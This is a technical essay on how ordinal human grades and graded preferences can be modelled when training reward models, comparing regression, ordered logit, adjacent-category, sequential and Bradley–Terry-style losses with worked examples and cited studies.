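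The comparison favours the ordinal model, because Howcroft and Rieser generated the data from an ordered probit and then fitted an ordered probit to it. Real annotators may not behave like an ordered probit, in which case the advantage could be smaller. The study is also about detecting a difference between two systems, whereas a reward model scores individual responses, so the result does not show that an ordinal loss halves the number of grades needed to train a reward model.

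Metric methods are still common. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, examined 94 papers from the 2024 edition of CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. For ordinal data, they counted 71 uses of analysis of variance, 84 t-tests and 10 uses of threshold models. Some tests with a reputation for being safe have the same weakness. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which the papers used 61 times, subtracts one grade from another and then ranks the differences. It therefore treats a move from 1 to 3 as larger than a move from 4 to 5, which the order of the grades alone cannot justify.

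### The case for averaging

The standard defence of metric methods is that they are robust. In *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics* (2010), Norman argued that studies going back to the 1930s show that t-tests, analysis of variance and correlations give reliable answers even when the data are not normal, and that researchers can use them on Likert data without fear of a wrong conclusion. One reason is that these methods compare averages, and the average of many grades is nearly normally distributed even if the grades themselves are not.

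This is right about estimating averages, and it also applies to reward models, but it doesn't make the steps between grades equal. Every entry in the relabelling table is a correct average, yet the three rows still differ on which response is better.

Syiem and Velloso report that the dispute is mostly about scales that add up many items. Researchers largely agree that a metric model is unsuitable for a single item, and a helpfulness grade is a single item.

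A better defence would be evidence that people do use the steps as if they were equal. Caspar Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur looked for it in questions about life satisfaction, whose answers economists often analyse as numbers. Bond and Lang had shown in 2019 that some monotone relabelling can reverse virtually any finding based on such scales. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur ask how extreme the relabelling has to be, and whether anyone uses a scale in such an extreme way.

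The number C measures non-linearity. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring grades, divided by its largest possible value. C is 0 when all gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. In the relabelling table, C is 0.43 for the second row and 0.60 for the third.

To find out which values of C are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people in the United States and Britain in April 2026. Each person rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart the eleven possible answers had been in their mind. The sliders started in random positions so that the screen would not suggest equal spacing. After removing people who failed the attention and comprehension checks, and correcting for people who left sliders in place to save effort, they found an average C of 0.174. About 36% of respondents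 said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a C above 0.5.

Three other methods gave broadly similar results. In one, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units, so the researchers could see how much actual height each step covered. This gave a C of about 0.14. The same method gave 0.17 and 0.24 for weight in two surveys, so those ratings were somewhat less linear. All the estimates were above zero, so people's use of a scale is close to, but not exactly, linear.

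Kaiser and Lepinteur next reran the regressions behind published papers, obtaining 28,522 estimates from 73 papers on well-being in leading economics journals and 23,104 from 16 papers on subjects such as trust, attitudes to risk and political preferences. The papers did not print most of the well-being estimates (23,200), typically those for control variables such as age or marital status. For each estimate they looked for the least extreme relabelling that would change its sign.

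A response's average label is the lowest label plus, for each step up the scale, the size of that step times the share of people who graded the response above that step. The share of people grading above 1 is 23 percentage points lower for B than for A, and the share grading above 2 is 25 points lower. B's share is 15 points higher above grade 3 and 33 points higher above grade 4. With equal steps these differences cancel, so the two responses tie. B has the higher average if the top steps are larger, and A does if the bottom steps are larger. If B had led at all four steps, no relabelling that kept the grades in order could have put A ahead. Kaiser and Lepinteur apply the same test to regression coefficients.

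In the well-being papers, about 60% of the estimates change sign under some relabelling, but only about 25% do when C stays within the realistic range of 0.15 to 0.20. Within that range, the estimates on which the papers base their conclusions almost never change sign if they were significant at the 5% level. The results for trust, risk and politics are similar.

Statistical significance is less robust to relabelling. Estimates significant at the 0.1% level nearly always remain significant at the 5% level, but those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 can easily lose significance under a realistic relabelling.

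The relative sizes of coefficients are the least reliable result. Economists use the ratio of two coefficients to estimate how much extra income would make up for losing a job, and this ratio can vary substantially even for realistic values of C.

For a reward model, the findings on signs are reassuring when two responses have clearly different grades, but less so when the grades are close. A formula in the paper implies that, when two responses divide people as differently as A and B do, a C of 0.17 is enough to reverse a lead of up to about 0.3 of a grade. Labelling the top grade 5.8 instead of 5 produces a C of 0.17 and puts B ahead of A by 3.67 to 3.41.

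The finding on relative sizes is more worrying because policy training depends on how large the differences between rewards are. Training constantly involves trade-offs like the one between income and work, such as how much extra length is acceptable for one more correct detail. Realistically unequal steps between grades can change these trade-offs without changing which qualities count as good.

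The measurements of C come from people describing themselves on scales from 0 to 10. Annotators who grade a chatbot have five grades, each with a written definition. These definitions may make the steps between grades more equal or less equal, and we can't tell which from a survey about life satisfaction.

### Regression reward models in practice

NVIDIA made its HelpSteer2 data set for regression. As with the comparisons, the researchers dropped outlying grades and averaged the rest. They therefore treat grades as numbers twice, once when they average the annotators' grades and again in the loss. In psychology, researchers often publish the average rating of each item they study. Taylor, Sereno and colleagues (2023) warn that these averages can be distorted if people use the scale non-linearly.

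In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues build a regression model by adding a linear layer to a language model with 70 billion parameters. The layer reads the model's internal state at the end of the response and produces five numbers, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Training minimises their squared error. The labels run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, which doesn't affect the policy because it lowers every reward by the same amount. A weighted sum normally combines the five outputs into one reward, so the developer must decide how many points of verbosity equal a point of correctness. The researchers also trained a model on helpfulness alone, which avoids that decision.

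In one study, researchers compared regression with the Bradley–Terry model to see which makes the better reward model. Earlier comparisons were hard to interpret because the two methods had used different data. The researchers therefore used the same prompts and responses for both methods and started every model from the same language model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must score a good response above a worse one.

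| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, ignoring the strength of preference | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighting each pair by the strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch differ by 0.3 points, too little to show which is better on a test of this size. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in it. The plain Bradley–Terry loss, which ignores the strength of each preference, did worse.

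Training on the grades first and the comparisons second worked better than training on either alone, and a further adjustment of the weights raised the score to 94.1. The researchers think that the two kinds of judgement contain complementary information, which fits their finding that annotators often prefer one of two responses with the same grade. But the second stage helped only when the loss weighted the pairs by strength of preference. Continuing with the plain Bradley–Terry loss lowered the regression model's score from 93.0 to 92.7.

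RewardBench checks only which of two responses gets the higher reward, so it cannot test whether it is reasonable to assume equal steps between grades. The tie between regression and Bradley–Terry is evidence that treating grades as numbers does little harm to the ranking of responses, but it is not evidence about the sizes of the differences, where Kaiser and Lepinteur found problems.

One practical advantage of regression is that its rewards usually stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the grades, so a 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt. Wang and colleagues call these rewards well calibrated, by which they mean that the numbers are interpretable, not that the model predicts probabilities. Their best Bradley–Terry model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, which can be interpreted only by comparing the rewards of responses to the same prompt. They therefore recommend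 regression for filtering training data, where a developer may want to keep every response above a fixed standard. They recommend Bradley–Terry models for training a policy because these models reached the highest accuracy.

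## Grades as intervals of a hidden score

Regression needs a number for every grade, and the choice of numbers can affect which response ranks higher. A threshold model doesn't need these numbers because it treats each grade as an interval of the annotator's hidden score. The political scientists Richard McKelvey and William Zavoina published the ordered probit in 1975. In 1980 the statistician Peter McCullagh described a wider family of threshold models, including the ordered logit, which uses logistic noise.

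### From a hidden score to five grades

An annotator's hidden score for a response is s + e. The term s is a property of the response, and in a reward model it is the network's single output. The noise e covers differences between annotators and changes of mind. Four thresholds, θ₁ to θ₄, separate the five grades, with θ₁ between grades 1 and 2 and so on. The thresholds are the same for all responses.

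Let F(t) be the probability that the noise is at most t. Then

P(grade k or lower) = F(θ_k − s),

P(grade k) = F(θ_k − s) − F(θ_{k−1} − s),

where the first term is 1 for the top grade and the second is 0 for the bottom grade. The ordered logit uses the logistic function σ for F, and the ordered probit uses the normal distribution.

Suppose the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and a response has a score of 1. Under the ordered logit, the response gets a grade of 1 with probability σ(−3) = 0.047, and a grade of 2 or lower with probability σ(−1.5) = 0.182. The probability of exactly 2 is the difference, 0.135. The table also shows scores of 0 and 2.

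| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | 0.119 | 0.258 | 0.245 | 0.258 | 0.119 |
| Score 1 | 0.047 | 0.135 | 0.195 | 0.354 | 0.269 |
| Score 2 | 0.018 | 0.058 | 0.107 | 0.318 | 0.500 |

Raising the score from 1 to 2 multiplies the odds of a 5 by e, or about 2.72, from 0.37 to 1. It multiplies the odds of a 4 or 5 by the same factor, from 1.65 to 4.48, and the same holds at the other two thresholds. This is the equal-effects assumption, which real data can contradict.

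### The likelihood and its gradient

For a response with grade y, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of that grade:

−log[σ(θ_y − s) − σ(θ_{y−1} − s)].

Its derivative is unusually simple. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so differentiating puts a difference of two such products over the probability of the grade. The probability is a factor of the numerator and cancels, which leaves

d(loss)/ds = P(grade above y) − P(grade below y).

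Gradient descent therefore pushes the score up in proportion to the predicted probability of a grade below the observed one minus that of a grade above it. For the response with a score of 1, an observed 4 gives a push of 0.378 − 0.269 = +0.11, while grades 1, 2, 3 and 5 give −0.95, −0.77, −0.44 and +0.73. The loss accounts for the order of the grades, since a lower grade always pulls the score down harder or pushes it up less. The push never exceeds 1 in size, so one careless grade has less influence than under squared error, where the push grows in proportion to the error.

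Training adjusts the thresholds at the same time. An observed 4 moves θ₃ down and θ₄ up, which widens the interval for a 4. An observed 3 moves θ₃ back up, and an observed 5 moves θ₄ back down. The thresholds must stay in order, which a developer can ensure by learning the first threshold and the logarithms of the gaps between consecutive thresholds.

Statisticians usually make s a weighted sum of fixed features. Christensen's *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal* explains that the likelihood then has a single peak, so fitting cannot get stuck at a lower peak. This is not guaranteed for a neural network that learns its own features.

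Christensen fits an ordered logit to 72 ratings of how bitter a wine tastes, from 1 to 5. Nine judges tasted wines that differed in the temperature during production and in whether the juice had been in contact with the grape skins. The fitted thresholds are −1.34, 1.25, 3.47 and 5.01. Warmth raises the score by 2.50 and skin contact by 1.53, so contact multiplies the odds of a more bitter grade by 4.6. Warm wine with skin contact has a score of 4.03, and its predicted chance of a 5 is 27%. The judges gave it that grade in 5 of 18 tastings, or 28%.

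### Why the origin and the noise need a convention

Nobody observes the latent score, so we cannot determine its zero or the size of its unit from grades. For example, doubling the thresholds −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 and the score of 1, then adding 20 to each, gives thresholds of 16, 19, 21 and 24 and a score of 22. If the noise is also twice as wide, every grade keeps the same probability, so we could not distinguish the two versions however many grades we collected.

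Statisticians conventionally set the zero point of s by leaving the constant out of its formula or setting one threshold to zero, and they set its scale by fixing the size of the noise. Standard logistic noise has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81, while the ordered probit fixes the standard deviation at 1. Scores from an ordered logit are therefore larger than those from an ordered probit on the same data, usually by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8.

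Only the score's unit matters for policy training. A developer who replaces an ordered probit with an ordered logit and keeps the same β in effect weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The noise convention also affects the spacing of the rewards.

### Merging grades

If a developer merges grades 4 and 5 because they seem too similar, the ordered logit loses its threshold at 2 and nothing else changes. The response still has a score of 1, and its chance of getting the merged grade is 0.354 + 0.269 ≈ 0.622. Agresti (1999), in *Modelling Ordered Categorical Data*, states the general rule: if the ordered logit holds for one list of grades, it holds with the same effects however an analyst merges neighbouring grades.

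This is useful for reward modelling because data sets differ in how finely people grade. A score difference of 1 multiplies the odds of exceeding any threshold by 2.72, whether the form has three grades or seven. Two data sets could therefore share one reward model, with separate thresholds for each, provided that people answer both forms from the same underlying impression. Expected grades can't be compared across forms in this way, because an average of 3.5 means different things on a five-grade form and a seven-grade form.

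### One score cannot describe a divided audience

Responses A and B from the earlier example both average 3.35, but people agree about A and are split on B. An ordered logit fitted to the two hundred grades puts B ahead by about 0.3. The standard error is almost as large, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

The model fits poorly. It predicts that 31% of people give A a 3 and 28% give B a 3, when the true figures are 50% and 10%. It has only one number to distinguish the responses, and changing that number moves the whole distribution up or down. Agresti notes that under the ordered logit, a response with a better chance than another of exceeding one threshold always has a better chance of exceeding all of them. A and B don't fit this pattern, because B has a better chance than A of a 5 but a worse chance of avoiding a 1.

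The usual remedy is to let the noise differ between responses, as in the film example. If A's grades fix the thresholds and B's noise is about 4.5 times as wide, the model reproduces all of B's frequencies to within four percentage points. A reward model could predict the width of the noise with a second output. The single-peak guarantee then fails even for fixed features, and the developer has to decide whether disagreement should count for or against a response.

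### Adjacent-category and sequential models

A threshold model is also called a cumulative model, because each equation concerns all the grades up to a certain point. Two other ordered models use a single score per response but compare different sets of grades:

| Model | What s − θ_k is the log-odds of |
|---|---|
| Cumulative (ordered logit) | a grade above k, against k or lower |
| Adjacent-category | grade k + 1, against grade k |
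| Sequential | a grade above k, against k, among grades of k or higher |

The same parameter values give different grade probabilities in the three models. With a score of 1 and values of −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 for θ₁ to θ₄, the chance of a 5 is 27% in the cumulative model, 17% in the adjacent-category model and 13% in the sequential model.

In an adjacent-category model, θ_k is the score at which grades k and k + 1 are equally likely. Educational testers use this model widely, but it doesn't offer a simple explanation of how a person arrives at a grade. Unlike in a cumulative model, merging grades changes the effect of the score. If grades 4 and 5 become one, the score's effect on the log-odds of the merged grade against a 3 is no longer 1 but varies between 1 and 2, depending on the score. Agresti reports that the two models usually fit well in the same situations and lead to similar conclusions,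 so the choice can depend on which comparison an analyst wants to interpret.

A sequential model suits grades that people reach step by step. An annotator might ask whether a response is at all useful, then whether it meets the main request, then whether it needs any improvement, and stop at the first "no". An annotator who starts by asking whether the response is perfect and works down follows a different model, whereas reversing the list of grades in a cumulative or adjacent-category model with logistic noise only changes the signs.

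This choice can change how responses A and B rank. In an adjacent-category model, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a response's score is the observed grade minus the expected grade, summed over its grades. At the best fit this sum is zero, so the expected grade equals the average grade. A and B have the same average, so the model gives them the same score, as regression does, even though nobody specified that the steps between grades were equal. The sequential model ranks B higher if annotators work up from the lowest grade, and A higher if they work down from the highest.

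### The all-threshold loss

A developer can also keep the thresholds and replace the likelihood. A grade of 4 on a five-grade form answers four yes-or-no questions, namely whether the score is above θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄. The all-threshold loss adds up an ordinary binary loss for each:

Σ −log σ(s − θ_k) over thresholds below the grade, plus Σ −log σ(θ_k − s) over the rest.

Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2014) explain the reasoning behind the all-threshold loss in *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*. The number of steps by which a predicted grade misses equals the number of thresholds for which the predicted score is on the wrong side. Counting these errors gives a loss with sudden jumps, which is hard to minimise, so the all-threshold loss replaces each count with a smooth curve. The related immediate-threshold loss penalises errors only at the two thresholds next to the observed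 grade, and so targets the chance of an exact match. Afsharrad and colleagues leave it out of their work on reward models because it did worse in earlier experiments.

Pedregosa and colleagues prove that the all-threshold loss is consistent for absolute error. With unlimited data and complete freedom to choose the prediction at each threshold, minimising the loss gives the grade predictions that are off by the fewest steps on average. The ordered logit's likelihood is consistent too. With logistic curves, the best value at each threshold is the true log-odds of a grade at or below it, so the all-threshold loss also recovers the right probabilities. Pedregosa and colleagues also adapted the all-threshold loss to squared error, and this version beat least squares on seven of nine data sets.

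The proof does not carry over directly to a reward model, where one score moves the predictions at all the thresholds together. In that case the two losses can favour different responses. Differentiating the all-threshold loss gives a push of

observed grade − expected grade,

where the expected grade comes from the ordered logit's probabilities. For the response with a score of 1, the expected grade is 3.66. An observed 1 gives a push of −2.66, almost three times the −0.95 that the likelihood gives, and an observed 4 gives +0.34 instead of +0.11.

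At the minimum of the all-threshold loss, the expected grade again equals the average grade. This loss therefore gives A and B the same score, while maximizing the likelihood of the same model gives B a higher score.

| Method | Response with the higher score |
|---|---|
| Regression on the numbers 1 to 5 | Tie |
| Ordered logit, all-threshold loss | Tie |
| Adjacent-category model | Tie |
| Ordered logit, likelihood | B |
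| Sequential model, working up | B |
| Sequential model, working down | A |

None of these results depends on unusual labels for the grades. When people disagree in different ways about different responses, the order of the grades is not enough to rank the responses, and each loss has its own rule for weighing a 1 against a 5.

### Rating-based reinforcement learning

White and colleagues used grades to train simulated robots. A person watches a one- or two-second clip of a robot and grades it, for example as "bad", "ok" or "good". The reward model gives a reward to each moment of the clip, and the discounted sum of these rewards is the clip's return. The method rescales the returns so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1.

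The boundaries between grades depend on how often the person used each grade. If 30 of 100 clips received the lowest grade, the first boundary lies halfway between the 30th and 31st lowest returns. The model then gives each grade to as many clips as the person did, but not necessarily to the same clips. The boundaries thus adapt to a strict or lenient rater. But both the boundaries and the rescaling depend on the clips collected so far, so one clip with an exceptionally high return can push the rescaled returns of all the others towards 0.

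Call the boundaries b₀ = 0, b₁, b₂ and so on up to 1, so that grade i lies between b_{i−1} and b_i. For a clip with rescaled return R, the probability of grade i is proportional to

exp[−k (R − b_{i−1})(R − b_i)].

The product is negative when R lies between the two boundaries, so the grade whose interval contains the return is the most likely. The developer chooses the constant k, which sets how sharply the probabilities change.

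This looks unlike any of the ordered models above, but it is one of them. Dividing the probability of grade i + 1 by that of grade i and taking the logarithm gives

−k(R − b_i)(R − b_{i+1}) + k(R − b_{i−1})(R − b_i) = k (b_{i+1} − b_{i−1})(R − b_i).

The log-odds between two neighbouring grades equal k times the combined width of the two grades times the distance of the return from their shared boundary. This is an adjacent-category model. If all grades are equally wide, the return has the same effect on every pair of neighbours. Otherwise it has a larger effect on pairs with a greater combined width, and the model is a stereotype model whose grade scores are the midpoints of the intervals.

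#### The role of k

In an ordinary ordered logit, the size of the noise is set by convention because the scores can be rescaled to match. Here the returns must lie between 0 and 1, so k affects the predictions. With two grades, a boundary at 0.5 and k = 1, the predicted chance of the better grade ranges only from 38% for the worst clip to 62% for the best.

Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried values of k from 0.1 to 10 and recommend values near 1. On a walking task with two grades, the average return was 923 with k = 1 and 839 with k = 10, although the best value varied between tasks. A program assigned the grades in these tests without error by cutting the true return at fixed points, so accurate probabilities would have been close to 0 or 1, which requires a large k. A reward model can evidently train a good policy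 even when its grade probabilities are badly calibrated. One possible reason is that k also changes the size of the gradients, much as a learning rate does.

Rose and colleagues also tested an alternative formula based on the distance between a return and the midpoint of each grade. The return affects the log-odds between grades exactly as it does in the original formula. The two formulas differ only in the points at which neighbouring grades are equally likely, and when the grades are equally wide, they are the same model.

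#### How many grades, and which people

More grades did not always help. When a program assigned the grades, White and colleagues found that a larger number of grades improved results on the walking task but worsened them for a four-legged robot. When one of the paper's authors rated a running task, three to seven grades worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people struggle to keep the meaning of each grade consistent when there are too many. The evidence is weak because the test with a human rater used one expert and three runs for each number of grades.

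They then recruited 20 people with no experience of the tasks. Each person spent 30 minutes grading clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order. Training on grades worked about as well as training on comparisons, or better. People gave about 14 grades per minute but 8.7 comparisons. They found comparing more demanding, though they liked the two methods equally. The results support judging clips one at a time, but the study used only two grades, "good" and "bad", so it cannot test an ordered model. With two grades, the cumulative, adjacent-category and sequential models are the same.

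### Does the loss ignore order?

In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) criticise the earlier method for training with cross-entropy. They argue that this loss treats each grade independently, so it cannot reflect that a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the observed grade, so it ignores the order of the grades in a softmax model that learns a free score for every grade. Here the loss does reflect the order, because all the probabilities depend on one return. With five equally wide grades and k = 30, the value that Wu and colleagues use, a clip with a return of 0.7 is in the middle of the interval for a 4. The loss is 0.5 if the person gives a 4, 1.7 for a 3, 5.3 for a 2 and 11.3 for a 1.

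To fix this, they add a regression loss. They convert each grade into a target reward with a logarithm, which makes the steps between low grades larger than those between high grades. The regression loss penalises the squared distance between this target and the clip's predicted return. The total loss combines regression and cross-entropy, with weights learned during training.

Wu and colleagues tested this on six simulated control tasks, with two to six grade levels, 2,000 program-generated grades and ten runs per setting. The combined loss consistently beat the original method. With a suitable number of grade levels, it also beat training on the task's true reward, although choosing that number after seeing the results favours the new method. The combined loss did better than either part alone in nearly all settings, with small exceptions on a pole-balancing task and the walking task.

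The original loss already uses the order of the grades, so the improvement needs another explanation. The cross-entropy loss uses returns rescaled to between 0 and 1, so it does not change if every clip's return doubles, and it does not fix the size of the rewards that the policy receives. The regression loss does fix their size, because it ties each return to a definite target, and a steadier reward scale could well make policy training easier. Tuning may matter too. Rose and colleagues raised the original method's return on the running task with two grades from 130 to almost 300 just by changing the network's activation function. Because the grades came from a program, none of these results shows that the combined loss matches how people grade.

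### WildReward

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied an ordered loss to language models, using grades inferred from users' messages rather than given deliberately. The messages came from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. A user's next message can show what they thought of the last answer, but in a sample of 10,000 such messages, 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive.

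A language model sorted the messages into five levels: explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral or ambiguous, positive engagement such as a relevant follow-up question, and explicit satisfaction. The researchers moved about 12,000 neutral cases to the positive side because the same user had reacted well to a similar exchange just before or after. They also corrected 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. They then dropped the remaining neutral cases and numbered the other four levels 1 to 4, which left about 186,000 graded responses.

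With these 572 corrections, the smaller of the two reward models scored a refusal above an unsafe answer in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5% without them. Errors in the grades can evidently matter far more than the choice between two reasonable losses.

The loss adds up a binary cross-entropy for each of the three boundaries between the four grades, which is the form of the all-threshold loss. The reward is the expected grade:

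1 + P(grade above 1) + P(grade above 2) + P(grade above 3).

Peng and colleagues prefer this method to ordinary regression because it does not assume equal steps between the grades. The loss uses no grade numbers, but each boundary adds the same amount to the reward, so moving from rejection to correction counts as much as moving from engagement to satisfaction. With enough data and a flexible network, the expected grade equals the average of the grades, numbered 1 to 4, which regression with squared error also learns. Any advantage over regression must therefore come from faster learning or from the additional information in the three probabilities.

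The table compares their model with 8 billion parameters with the best of eight conventional reward models, two of which have 70 billion.

| Benchmark | WildReward-8B | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
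| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

The model is weak on RewardBench but clearly the best on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether superficial features such as length and style distort a reward model's scores. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long answers that are wrong. The models compared differ in data, base model and loss, so the comparison cannot show how much the ordered loss contributed.

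To measure calibration, they used half of the test pairs to fit a logistic curve that converts the difference in reward between two responses into the probability that the higher-scoring one is better. The expected calibration error was 2.8%, against 8.8% for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. This shows that larger differences in reward go with more reliable choices, but not that the model's predicted probabilities for the four grades are right.

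Another test checked whether rewards are comparable across prompts. On 948 held-out responses, the model was better than conventional models at separating responses users had liked from those they had disliked. Grades should have an advantage over comparisons here, because the Bradley–Terry model determines rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. However, the test labels came from the same sorting procedure as the training grades, which also favours the new model.

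Peng and colleagues also used the rewards to train a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt and was trained to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest-scoring one. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM supplied the rewards. Because this procedure uses only the order of the eight rewards, any transformation that preserved this order would have produced the same training pairs.

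## Graded comparisons of two responses

An annotator who compares two responses often says how much better the winner is. A threshold model can handle this grade like a grade for a single response, except that the hidden score is now the gap between the two rewards, d = r₁ − r₂. With three strengths of preference in each direction and a middle level, there are seven grades and six thresholds.

Comparisons also fix the zero point, which grades for single responses leave open. If someone swaps the two responses on the screen, d becomes −d and the grade should reverse. The thresholds must therefore be mirror images around zero. Suppose they are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, the noise is logistic, and response 1 has the higher reward by d = 1. The ordered logit then gives these probabilities:

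| Grade | Probability |
|---|---|
| Response 1 much better | 0.119 |
| Response 1 better | 0.258 |
| Response 1 slightly better | 0.245 |
| About equal | 0.195 |
| Response 2 slightly better | 0.107 |
| Response 2 better | 0.058 |
| Response 2 much better | 0.018 |

In total, the annotator prefers response 1 with probability 0.62. The Bradley–Terry model gives 0.73 for the same gap because its only threshold is at zero and it does not allow ties.

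### Ties in older statistics

Statisticians added ties to the Bradley–Terry model long before anyone trained a reward model. In 1967 Rao and Kupper proposed

P(response 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + λ exp(r₂)],

with the same formula reversed for response 2 and the remaining probability going to a tie. The constant λ is at least 1, and setting it to 1 removes ties. Dividing through by exp(r₁) turns the formula into σ(d − log λ), so this is an ordered logit with three grades and thresholds at ±log λ. With λ = 1.65 the thresholds are at ±0.5, and two equally good responses tie 24% of the time.

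Davidson's 1970 model gives a win for response 1, a tie and a win for response 2 probabilities proportional to exp(r₁), ν exp((r₁ + r₂)/2) and exp(r₂), respectively. A larger ν makes ties more likely. The log-odds of a win for response 1 against a tie are d/2 − log ν, so this is an adjacent-category model. When the model is fitted, a tie counts as exactly half a win for each response. In 1992, Agresti extended both approaches to longer preference scales, with a cumulative model that includes Rao and Kupper's as a special case and an adjacent-category model that includes Davidson's.

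Dropping ties distorts the rewards under Rao and Kupper's model but not under Davidson's. Under Davidson's model, the odds of a win against a loss are exp(d) with or without ties, so dropping them only wastes data. Under Rao and Kupper's model with λ = 1.65, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the remaining pairs would estimate a true gap of 1 as 1.23 and a true gap of 4 as 4.48. Small gaps grow by a larger percentage than large ones, so dropping ties changes the relative spacing of the rewards as well as their scale.

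Dropping ties is common. Wang and colleagues left out the 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs with a grade of 0 because they took that grade as a sign of low confidence. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* achieves the same result by entering response 1 of a tied pair as both the winner and the loser. The reward gap is then always zero, so the pair has no effect on the Bradley–Terry loss.

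Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, consider Rao and Kupper's model needlessly complicated for reward learning because developers would have to tune λ, and a scale with five grades would need further constants. They add that a reward model need not predict how often people will call a tie. The first objection is weak, since λ is just a threshold and gradient descent can learn it along with the rest of the network. In making the second, they overlook the effect that ignoring ties can have on the rewards.

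### Margin, scaled and soft-label losses

Most developers who use the strength of a preference have kept the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusted it. Three adjustments are common. In each, d is the winner's reward minus the loser's.

The **margin loss** is −log σ(d − m), where d is the gap between the two responses' rewards and m is a margin the developer picks for each strength of preference. Afsharrad and colleagues trace this loss to Meta's Llama 2, whose developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four strengths, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". A margin of 3 assumes that "significantly better" means a gap of at least about 3. For this top grade, the loss is exactly the ordered logit's loss with the threshold fixed at 3. For lower grades, the loss sets no upper limit on the gap, so it treats "slightly better" as "slightly better or more".

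Wang and colleagues introduced the **scaled loss**, −m log σ(d), for HelpSteer2, with m equal to 1, 2 or 3 depending on the strength of the preference. One "much better" therefore counts as three votes of "slightly better". If two people find response 1 slightly better and one finds response 2 much better, response 2 wins by three votes to two. The loss is then lowest when response 1's reward minus response 2's is log(2/3) = −0.41, while the ordinary loss would put response 1 ahead by log 2 = 0.69.

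The **soft-label loss** is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), where p is the assumed probability that the winner is better, for example 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65. The loss is lowest when d = log[p/(1 − p)], so these values correspond to target gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. Apple's researchers used this loss for the company's language models.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap up during training, with negative numbers for a push down. The ordered logit again uses the thresholds ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.

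| Loss | "Much better", gap 0 | "Much better", gap 3 | "Slightly better", gap 0 | "Slightly better", gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Margin (3 and 1) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Scaled (3 and 1) | 1.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Soft label (0.95 and 0.75) | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Ordered logit | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.74 |

When the gap between two responses' rewards is too large for the grade "slightly better", only the soft-label loss and the ordered logit shrink it. The margin and scaled losses keep widening the gap, though more weakly as it grows.

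In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the margin loss and the ordinary loss both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, but the margin loss did better on safety (94.6 against 90.5) and worse on reasoning (94.8 against 97.9). The choice of loss made little difference in direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on the comparisons without first training a reward model. The three versions of the loss scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the Arena Hard benchmark, with margins of error of about 3 points.

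### Grades as shares of the population

Liu and colleagues give a condition under which the soft-label loss is justified, even though its numbers look arbitrary. Each grade gets a label Z between 0 and 1, such as 0 for "worse", 0.5 for "same" and 1 for "better". The condition, called marginal unbiasedness, is that the average label people would give a pair equals the share of the population that prefers response 1. For example, if 80% prefer response 1, the condition holds when annotators answer "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, because the average label is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

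The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so its expected value depends only on the average label. Every scale that meets the condition therefore leads to the same rewards if data are unlimited. Finer scales help when data are limited, because their labels are less noisy. For the pair with an 80% share, the variance of a single label can fall from 0.16 with two options to 0.06 with three and 0.01 with five (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1).

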